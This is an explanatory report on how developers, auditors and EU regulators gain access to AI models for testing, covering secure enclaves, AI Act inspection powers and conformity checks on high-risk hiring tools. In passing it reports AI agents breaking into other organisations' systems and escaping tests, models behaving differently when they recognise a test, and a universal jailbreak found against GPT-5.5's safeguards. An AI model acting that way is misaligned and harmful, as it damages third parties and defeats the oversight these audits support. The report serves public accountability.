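A few lines hidden in the blacked-out code could copy the questions and send them to Google. To prevent this, hidden code may use only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave. Software checks that the code uses only approved functions, so an evaluator can approve it without reading all of it.

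The table shows what each side could see in AVERI's test.

| Material | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Test questions | No | Yes |
| Model's answers | No | Yes |
| Code for running the model | Yes | Only in part |
| Findings | A confidential report from AVERI | Yes |

MINT Research notes that nobody published a safety score. The public learned that the method could work on a commercial model, but not how well the model had done.

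### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues disclose that the pilot fell short of its design in several ways. Gemini relied on some of Google's proprietary components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew and accepted this, but the guarantee that hidden code could not leak the questions did not cover those components.

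AVERI also depended on Google to confirm what the enclave was running. The enclave's operating system is open source, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy to compare with the one in use, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation.

This matters because enclaves exist to protect users from a dishonest cloud company. Trask and colleagues explain that such a company would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to break the protection. In this test the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and had the most to gain from seeing the questions. There is no sign that Google saw them, but a stronger test would use another company's cloud and an independent verification service. Google's weights should be safe there too if enclaves protect secrets as well as Google believes.

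An earlier pilot in 2024 had a cleaner separation but much less at stake. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the evaluation software, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows from a public biology dataset. MINT Research reports that they ran the test on Microsoft's cloud, which neither party owned, and that transferring the material and running the test took 71 seconds. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not protect anybody's real secrets. The 2024 pilot tested the software, while the 2026 pilot also tested whether a company would trust the software with a valuable model.

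Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, far below the 72-fold increase for Anthropic's cryptographic proofs. However, they take the figure from a 2023 article by the chip maker NVIDIA and don't report measuring it in the pilot. The pilot also needed only one graphics processor, while the largest models run on many, and the connections between them would need encryption as well. Trask and colleagues think the main burden is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

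### Secure rooms, staged disclosure and the limits of technology

Secure rooms are a simpler option. The tester works in a guarded room on a computer without internet access, and someone checks anything taken out. This protects weights and documents without special hardware, and the tester can follow an unexpected lead or question an engineer, as METR's researchers did on their visits to OpenAI. But if the developer owns the room and the computer, it may be able to read the test questions. Gauci's version would avoid this because the authority runs the facility.

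Access can also come in stages. An auditor starts with the ranking tool's outputs and sees the training data or source code only if the outputs raise a question that the auditor can't answer from them alone. Many audits would then end before anyone saw a valuable secret. But somebody has to decide when the next stage is justified, and a developer with something to hide would oppose it every time.

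Enclaves may eventually also support deeper testing. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would let an auditor record and alter a model's activations while controlling what data leaves the enclave. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues present a prototype they built for developers and auditors who don't trust each other. It would also let users verify that they are using a model that passed the audit.

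Technical safeguards therefore protect well against the theft of weights, and fairly well against the exposure of personal data and test questions. They can keep dangerous information from the public, but not from a tester who has to judge the model's answers. They help least when the auditor must understand a commercial secret, such as why a laboratory changed its training method. An auditor can't learn that by running approved code in an enclave, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality duties.

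An enclave also doesn't oblige a developer to take part. The double-blind procedure requires both sides to approve the code, so a developer can block a test it dislikes by withholding approval, without citing secrecy. Removing that veto would require a legal power to compel access.

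## Public inspection of general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to order providers of general-purpose models to open their models for testing, and to fine providers that refuse. Its known actions by early December were all requests for information, so the legal text is still the best guide to what the testing power could achieve.

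### From monitoring to recall

Suppose the laboratory whose model sits inside the CV-ranking tool also claims that the model can't help anyone culture a pathogen, and the AI Office doubts this. The AI Act gives the Office these steps:

1. *Monitoring (Article 89).* The Office watches whether providers meet their duties and keep to the Code of Practice. Through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), firms that build on a model can report that its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The software firm could use this channel if the laboratory refused to explain the model's limits.
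2. *Alert (Article 90).* A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category.
3. *Request for information (Article 91).* The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires the provider to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance.
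4. *Structured dialogue.* The Office can discuss the laboratory's internal tests and safeguards with it before demanding more.
5. *Request for access (Article 92).* The Commission can order the laboratory to let officials or outside experts test the model.
6. *Measures (Article 93).* The Commission can require changes, or take the model off the EU market.

The Office can request information without an alert, and the dialogue is optional. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that if a provider offers commitments during the dialogue to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. EU competition authorities settle many cases in a similar way.

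*Article 93* allows the European Commission to require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Officials who want better safeguards against misuse in biology must therefore test the model first, unless the laboratory offers commitments. Oddly, the article does not set this condition for withdrawing or recalling a model, and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

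### Two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate systemic risk. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so it must ask for documents first. If a provider sent only a one-page summary of its virology tests, the Office could easily show that this was insufficient. It would have more trouble if the provider answered every question in detail and officials simply doubted that the results were true. "Insufficient" ought to cover that situation, since officials can't verify the results from the provider's documents alone. But the provider could argue that the Office needs a specific reason for doubt, and no court has yet settled the point.

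The AI Office can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first requesting information, but only if the model belongs to the systemic-risk category. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the Office may do this "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, which implies that it can also act without an alert. Systemic risk is the easier ground to use for the leading laboratories' models, so insufficient documentation will matter mainly as a ground for evaluating less capable models.

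### What the Commission can demand to see

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the practical rules. To get access, the Commission adopts a decision specifying the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The table lists the kinds of access the regulation mentions, with an example of what each might be used for.

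| Access | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Programming interface | Measuring how often the model refuses dangerous requests |
| Model weights | Training the model further to see whether a removed ability returns |
| Source code | Finding out how filters and the model work together |
| Hosting infrastructure | Checking which version answers the testers' queries |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state while it runs | Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested |
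| Internal access, up to everything employees have | Using versions without safeguards and the laboratory's own testing tools |

The Commission can ask for any access to the model that an employee of the developer has, and the regulation allows it to ask for more. This power covers at least as much access to the model itself as the most demanding level that Charnock and colleagues proposed. Unlike Apollo Research's rule, it doesn't depend on what access the developer's own evaluators used.

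Providers must make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially impede[s]" an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and for the number of queries the interface must handle.

The provider may have to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do, as far as needed to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. This is meant to keep the test questions from the provider, as AVERI's secure enclave did. Because the provider itself switches the logging off, officials would need access to the hosting infrastructure to confirm that it had done so. They would also have to keep good records of their own in case the provider later disputed the results.

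The laboratory will still know roughly what to expect, because a request for access must state its purpose and reasons. Officials who suspect that a model behaves differently under a declared test could compare the results with answers from ordinary customer accounts, which they can open without using Article 92.

Article 92 concerns the model and doesn't mention entering offices or questioning staff. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's employees during investigations. The Commission could also ask for internal documents under Article 91 to check claims about the company's conduct.

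### Who may do the testing

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can choose the experts through an open call, keep a standing list of people who answered one, hire them through public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against an expert but doesn't automatically exclude them.

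METR and Apollo Research have agreements with OpenAI, and METR also has one with Anthropic. If the Commission excluded them from inspections because of these agreements, it would lose some of the few outsiders who have examined leading models in depth. If it ignored the agreements, a developer could be judged by an organisation that relies on that developer for access to its next model. The Commission could reasonably let such an organisation design the tests while others run them and write the findings.

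A provider can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria, if the expert's circumstances change enough to put their independence in serious doubt, or if the expert stops protecting confidential information properly. Under the EU Code of Practice, by contrast, the developer chooses the outside evaluator and writes the contract.

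### Replies, secrets and emergencies

The Commission can request information and access to a model without opening formal proceedings. It opens proceedings when it is considering a fine, and must then send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. A draft of the rules guaranteed only 14 days (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*). Three weeks is a short time to dispute whether a complicated experiment was sound, but the Commission can allow longer.

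The provider can see the documents the findings rely on, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file if they promise not to share it, even with the provider.

These rules also partly answer Gauci's complaint that the AI Act has no procedure for disputes over secrecy. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality. If the company misses it, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, it must give the company a week to object before disclosing anything. But this procedure covers only documents that the Commission already holds. A provider that refuses to hand over its source code is defying an order for access, for which the Commission can fine it.

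The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that on first examination the provider seems to have broken the Act. It therefore could not use this power against a dangerous model whose provider had done everything the Act required.

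The public may learn little from an inspection, because the Commission must protect business secrets in what it discloses and the regulation doesn't require it to publish evaluation results. A successful inspection would let officials verify the laboratory's claim about pathogens, but the public would have to take their word for it.

### A slow interface to a filtered model

The laboratory could respond to the order by offering an interface that accepts 100 queries a day and runs every answer through its usual filters. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 3% one takes about 3,800 queries on each side of the comparison, so each side would take 38 days at that limit. Tests of AI agents could take far longer, because a single task may require hundreds of exchanges with the model.

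The limit on queries is the easier problem for the Commission. It can write the required number into its decision, and a provider that allowed fewer would be breaking a specific order. A provider that serves millions of customers would struggle to argue that it lacks the computing capacity to answer 3,800 queries in a day. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons, but the Commission must consider whether a delay would harm the investigation.

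Officials checking the public product should leave the filters on, but the filters are an obstacle to finding out what information the model itself can provide. For that, officials need the filters off and probably a helpful-only version, which the Commission can ask for if the developer's employees already have one.

The provider might not have made a version of the model without safeguards. The regulation entitles the Commission to access, but it isn't clear that this includes making the provider build something new. Officials could instead ask for the weights and remove the safeguards themselves, which takes skill and computing power. The regulation also leaves open whether "access to model weights" means receiving a copy or working with the weights on the provider's machines. The Commission would have to settle that in its decision.

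If the laboratory insisted that its interface was adequate, it could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, though this wouldn't automatically suspend the decision. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and that period is paused while a court reviews the Commission's decision, so the laboratory couldn't escape a fine by litigating until the time ran out. But litigation might delay the test until customers had moved on to a newer model.

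### Unreleased models and providers outside the EU

The AI Act's coverage is least certain for models that a company uses only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Unreleased models can still cause harm, as when one carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

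*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's view that the Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This broad reading makes sense for a model that the company later sells, because some risks arise during training and a check at launch would come too late. It is harder to defend for a prototype that never reaches a customer. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using the powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions" because the Act is product legislation.

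The Act's preamble offers a possible middle course. It says the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory that relied on an unreleased model to build or run its commercial products might not qualify for that exception. This is only an argument, and the text was not written for agents that escape from tests.

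Even if the Act covers such a model, withdrawing it from the market would be no use because it was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut the model down. OpenAI told METR's team that it had shut down the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The Commission's clearest legal way to examine that incident may therefore be through GPT-5.6 Sol, which played only a small part in it.

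Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, with an exception for some open-source models. Mätzler, whose firm acts as such a representative, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed one. A company with no representative, staff or assets in the EU could ignore a request, and the Commission might then struggle to collect a fine. The Commission could still threaten to shut the company out of the EU market, which is serious for a company that sells subscriptions there.

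That threat is weaker against a foreign developer that publishes its weights, because Europeans who have downloaded the model can keep using it. But the AI Office can also download the weights and run almost any test of the model without asking the developer. It would need the developer only for training data and internal records.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. More than thirty providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency, including missing summaries of training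 data. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

The safety questions covered how providers protect their models, whether they allow independent external testing, and how they monitor models after release. The Office is therefore using its power to demand documents in part to learn how well invited testing works. It could also ask providers for their contracts with testers, which would show what the testers had agreed not to publish.

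OpenAI and Anthropic have received the closest attention. After their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

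A compliance evaluation requires the Office to send questions before it demands access, so the slow start isn't evidence of timidity. Four months is also a short time. But the incidents happened in the summer, and evidence may be disappearing as the companies retire models. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier incident, in May. The Office had depended on the company to report that incident.

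The Office's staff is small, though published figures differ. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Three days later, McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These figures may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice.

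Virkkunen gave figures for staff but not for a testing budget. The budget may matter more, because the Office would need to pay for outside experts and for the computing power to run or retrain a large model on machines the provider doesn't control. It does have scientific help, though. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, would advise on testing, and that the scientific panel had 60 members.

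### Public testers that need consent

The UK's AI Security Institute has more testing experience than the AI Office but can't compel a developer to cooperate. In April 2026 it tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. The Institute was unable to verify the final version, and OpenAI released the model.

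The AI Office could have ordered access to that final version if it had held its powers then, but it might not have had test results before the release either. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote before taking its present name in 2025, estimates that light automated testing takes one to two weeks, including the report, and that the most thorough testing can take several weeks. The EU procedure also requires a consultation and a formal decision before testing begins. Developers who cooperate willingly can give testers access while there is still time to change the model, so a legal power works best as a fallback for when developers don't cooperate.

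The Institute also considered the science too new for its tests to certify that a system is safe. The AI Office faces the same limit, because its power to compel a laboratory to open its model does not make the tests more reliable.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). No statute sets out its duties, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so the government can change them without asking Congress.

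CAISI's independence is in doubt because it needs developers' goodwill to get access and the administration's goodwill to use the results. In April 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its choice of director, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, while he was already joining. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that the centre was expected to keep evaluating models but might not be able to share its findings with the public. Some officials thought that an executive order had given its work to a new group. CAISI has supporters in Congress, including Senator Ted Budd, who praised its research in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), but a law defining its duties and its right to publish would protect it better.

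The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can compel companies to hand over evidence. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

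The agency is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. This is a good way to catch misleading statements about past tests, but it is less useful when nobody ran the test, because a subpoena for documents yields only existing records.

### Capacity, politics and the security of secrets

Critics of public inspection can reasonably doubt that a unit of about 40 people could keep up with several of the world's richest companies. Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced and cites the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even METR's team needed an AI model to read most of the transcripts at OpenAI.

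The Office doesn't have to test everything. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and one unexpected, thorough evaluation a year could make all of them more careful about what they claim. The Commission can also require the provider to supply the interface and the necessary speed, but it has to find the expertise elsewhere, and the independence rules narrow the pool of people it can hire. The objection is therefore a good reason to increase the Office's budget, and for the Office to choose its cases carefully until that happens.

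Political pressure may be harder to overcome. Most leading developers are American, and McNeil writes that recent EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements and wants more investment in AI, so it has reasons to avoid confrontation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers but needs political backing and resources.

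The formal procedure gives providers some protection against unjustified investigations. A request for access must state its reasons, and a provider singled out for its nationality could take the Commission to court. But these safeguards do not address a failure to investigate. The Commission "may", but need not, send requests, evaluate models and order measures. The scientific panel can warn it about a model, and a software firm can complain, but neither can force it to run a test.

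Developers may also fear that the state will fail to protect their secrets. A server in Brussels holding the weights of several leading models would be a target for intelligence services. The regulation requires outside experts to maintain appropriate security, and the Commission must assess their arrangements before appointing them. However, the regulation sets no specific technical standard for storing weights.

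The Commission could avoid holding weights by testing on the provider's machines, but the provider might then read its questions. An enclave could protect both the weights and the questions in some tests. For the rest, officials could ask their most sensitive questions only through the filtered product, using ordinary customer accounts, and use the provider's machines for work that needs the weights. The provider could still prepare for some tests, but that would be easier to fix than the theft of a model, because officials could write new questions.

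## Checks on high-risk AI systems

The AI Office has no inspection powers over the CV-ranking tool, because the software firm that makes it is independent of the laboratory that supplies the model. National authorities will check the tool once the high-risk duties start in December 2027. No one outside the firm has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. After that, a national authority can demand documents, data and sometimes source code, but its right to test the tool is less clearly worded.

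### Before the tool goes on sale

While a company is still designing an AI system, outsiders can test it only with the company's permission. Officials can be involved through a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a company develops a system under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan. The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union requires each member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either alone or jointly with other states. Joining is voluntary, so companies that want advice are more likely to take part than those with something to hide.

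Before selling the tool, the firm must complete a conformity assessment, for which the AI Act has two procedures. Under *internal control* (Annex VI), the firm does the assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and handling faults) follows the Act's rules. It also checks the technical documentation against the Act's requirements and confirms that it developed the tool as the documentation describes. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

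Under Annex VII, a notified body reviews the quality management system and the documentation. It can access the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, points out that notified bodies can't see source code, although the Commission's original proposal would have let them. She suggests that providers' fears about leaks explain the change. As a last resort, a notified body can examine the trained model's parameters instead.

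The kind of system determines the procedure:

- *Biometric systems in Annex III*, such as face recognition, need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. In that case it may choose internal control.
- *All other systems in Annex III*, including the ranking tool, use internal control.
- *AI in regulated products* (Annex I) follows the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added.

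Medical software that recommends or makes decisions needs an outside assessor, according to Söderlund, and for some devices the assessor must return for an audit at least once a year. Other manufacturers can avoid outside assessment if the law covering their product lets them rely on technical standards. The July 2026 amendments keep that option only for manufacturers that also apply standards covering all the AI requirements.

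A provider that needs a notified body can choose any in the EU, and it pays the fees. Notified bodies therefore compete for the business of the companies they assess, which gives them a reason not to be too strict.

### Why the missing standards matter

*Harmonised standards* are technical specifications that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that the provider has met the requirement the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. Standards could settle questions that the Act leaves open, such as how to measure a hiring tool's accuracy and when to report that accuracy separately by age group.

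The standards are late. Without them, the maker of a face-recognition system can't choose internal control and needs a notified body. The maker of a ranking tool assesses its own system either way, but without a standard it also chooses the test.

Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, proposes that instructions for use cover what a system can do and how well, what might make it fail, and how to interpret its outputs. The paper also proposes guidelines for each area of use, such as hiring, which could specify accuracy measures, testing procedures and shared test datasets. It comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, which received support or input for the project from Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and two national regulators.

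A shared test set would let the supermarket chain compare rival ranking tools, which it can't do while each firm tests its tool on CVs it picked itself. But somebody independent would have to run the tests and keep the set secret, or firms could train their tools on it.

Schnurr also proposes a minimum level of accuracy. A system should do at least as well as the average person at the same task, or as well as a non-AI system in common use if that system does better than people. Any other established AI systems would also count in the comparison. A provider whose system fell short could still sell it if the provider proved that the benefits to society outweighed the risks.

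Hiring is a difficult case for this rule. Suppose the ranking tool agrees with recruiters on 92% of applicants, while recruiters agree with one another on only 85%. The tool seems to pass, even though it may have learned the recruiters' prejudices along with their judgement. When there is no accepted measure of accuracy, Schnurr would ask whether the system is accurate enough to avoid creating risks for its intended users. But the intended users here are employers, and most of the risk falls on applicants, so a standard for hiring tools would have to protect applicants explicitly.

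### What a market surveillance authority can demand

Once a high-risk AI system is on sale, the market surveillance authority takes over checking it. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, which the July amendments left unchanged, the provider must give the authority full access to whatever documentation and training, validation and testing data it needs. The authority can ask for remote access.

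With this material, the authority could work out how the tool ranks applicants over fifty, even if the software firm had never measured it. It could take the CVs and recruiters' verdicts behind the 92% figure, along with the tool's scores from the test logs, and estimate each applicant's age from graduation dates.

The authority can get a system's source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must have either exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient.

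The authority also has the general powers in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's market surveillance law for products. It can enter business premises, carry out unannounced inspections and open an investigation on its own initiative.

### Can an authority run its own CVs through the tool?

Rawal and colleagues claim that Article 74(12), the paragraph on data and documentation, lets regulators see a system's outputs on fixed inputs but not obtain new predictions on inputs of their choice. If regulators had no other power, this would be a serious gap, because they could study how the tool treated the firm's test applicants but couldn't change the graduation date on a CV to see whether the score changed. The claim also suits the researchers' own method, which needs no new queries.

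They are right about that paragraph. It covers documents and data sets, and mentions programming interfaces as a way for the authority to access them. But it leaves intact the powers in Regulation 2019/1020, which include acquiring product samples, under a cover identity if necessary, and inspecting or reverse-engineering them. artificialintelligenceact.eu also has the provisions that extend that regulation to AI systems and let authorities use the sampling power remotely.

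An authority could therefore subscribe to the ranking tool as an invented employer and submit 10,000 CVs from each age group. The tool's provider wouldn't know which customer was the authority, so it couldn't give the authority a specially prepared version.

Other parts of the Act imply that authorities can test systems. The conditions for obtaining source code mention "testing or auditing procedures", and Article 77 requires the authority to organise a test in some circumstances.

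The sampling power works better for physical goods than for software that runs on the firm's own servers. An authority can take a device apart, but a subscription gives it only a login. If the firm sells only to large employers after several meetings, an authority posing as an invented company may not get even a login. It would then have to order the firm to provide access, and its right to do so is disputable. In July, lawmakers gave the AI Office an express power to order access to the systems it supervises. The Official Journal of the European Union describes this power as "in addition to" ordinary market surveillance powers. A provider could argue that national authorities therefore lack the power to order access. The authority could reply that its general power to demand technical information about a product is broad enough. Courts have had little occasion to decide, since the high-risk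 duties don't apply yet.

The claim is therefore too strong as a description of authorities' overall powers. An authority can test the tool as a customer, but it has no plainly worded right to make the firm open it for testing. The table compares the access different bodies can get.

| Material | Notified body, where one is required | Market surveillance authority | Body protecting fundamental rights |
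|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Through the market surveillance authority |
| Training and test data | Yes | Yes | Possibly, by the same route |
| Source code | No | As a last resort | No express right |
| Model parameters | As a last resort | No express right | No express right |
| Tests with its own inputs | Yes, if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory | Yes, by acquiring the product; a right to order access is uncertain | Can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test |

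The gap in the row for model parameters is odd. An authority investigating a biased ranking tool has an express right to see the code, which may show no sign of bias, but no express right to see the parameters, where the bias probably lies. It could try to obtain the parameters as technical information under the general product law.

### What an equality body can ask for

A 57-year-old applicant who suspects that the tool rejected her because of her age can't test it, but she can complain to the market surveillance authority or take her case to the national equality body. Article 77 gives powers to public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the fields these bodies cover in Austria, including equal treatment, data protection, employee protection and child protection.

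Until July 2026, the article allowed these bodies to request documentation themselves and required them to inform the market surveillance authority. They must now send requests under the AI Act to that authority, which must obtain the material from the company if necessary and pass it on "without undue delay". The amendment also widened their access from documentation on high-risk systems in the sensitive areas of Annex III to any information or documentation that exists because of the Act. The bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

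The change may save companies from answering the same questions twice, but it makes equality bodies depend on another office's speed and goodwill. In some countries that office may have no experience with discrimination.

If the documentation isn't enough to determine whether the firm broke the law, the equality body can make a reasoned request for a test. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* requires the market surveillance authority to organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. This is the clearest provision for an outside test of the ranking tool. It could be slow, because the equality body must first obtain the documents and find them insufficient, and neither step has a fixed deadline.

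In *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, a legal commentary on the original article, Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) note that the article leaves open what type of testing a body can require. The amendments did not settle this. For example, an equality body might want to submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent age, but an authority short of staff might just rerun the firm's own test.

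An employer can test the tool sooner, using its own login and its own applicants. Under the July amendments, employers that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not work. No other party may have access to the sensitive data. A supermarket chain could therefore compare rejection rates by ethnicity, but apparently could not give the records to a university that offered to check its results. Age does not legally count as sensitive data, so the restriction would not affect a test for age bias.

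### A tool built on somebody else's model

Article 74 entitles the authority to the data used to develop the ranking tool, but the software firm can hand over only what it has, which may be just its own CVs and test results. The laboratory has the data that trained the underlying language model, and the firm may have access to that model only through a paid interface.

Rawal and colleagues built a tool of this kind. They reproduced an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano picked suitable candidates for an IT job from summaries of their CVs. Race, gender and political orientation had negligible influence on the results. But the researchers could use the model only through OpenAI's interface, without access to its weights, so they had no other explanation method to compare with their own. A software firm in the same position could measure how its tool treats different applicants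 but would struggle to find out why.

Since July, breaking the rule that requires a written agreement between the firm and the laboratory can lead to a fine. But the agreement won't help the firm find the cause of a bias if the laboratory's standard terms give access only to the interface.

If a market surveillance authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model, Article 75(3) also lets it ask the AI Office, which can enforce access. The Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority could learn more about the model than the firm that sells the system knows. It could use the information to find the cause of a bias, but it would have to keep the model developer's secrets from the firm, even though the firm might need them to fix the problem.

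Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, found that companies had trouble working out who was responsible for what along this supply chain. Companies also complained about the transfer of liability and dependence on large providers. The study, for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society, all held in September and October 2025. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and the German AI Association, which supported the study, helped find contacts. The interviews predate the July amendments, but those left the terms of access to the parties, so the complaints probably still apply.

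### Which countries are ready

Each member state needs at least one market surveillance authority and one *notifying authority*, which approves and supervises notified bodies. Many missed the August 2025 deadline. The preface to the study by Hacker and colleagues refers to delays in "many member states". Neither that preface nor the preamble to the July amendments gives the number of states that now have working authorities or notified bodies.

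The amendments suggest that lawmakers expected a shortage of notified bodies. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may temporarily assess the AI in those products if they have already passed certain checks, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. There is no similar temporary arrangement for face recognition. The official list of codes that states use to record which systems each body is qualified to assess also dates only from July 2026. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, makers of biometric systems may find few bodies able to assess their systems.

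Even if a state has named its authority on time, that authority may be unable to test a language model. Söderlund argues that the AI Act establishes *qualified transparency*, in which companies disclose their secrets to a body that must keep them confidential. Frank Pasquale, the legal scholar who coined the term, saw it as a way to examine technology without exposing it to competitors. For this to protect the public, the body needs expertise, independence and the power to impose penalties.

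Expertise will be expensive. Söderlund cites the underfunded authorities that enforce EU data protection law as a worrying precedent. Söderlund also notes that more than 60% of EU companies trying to hire computing specialists have difficulty finding them, and public authorities will compete for the same people. The authorities can ask the AI Act's scientific panel for help, though they may have to pay for it.

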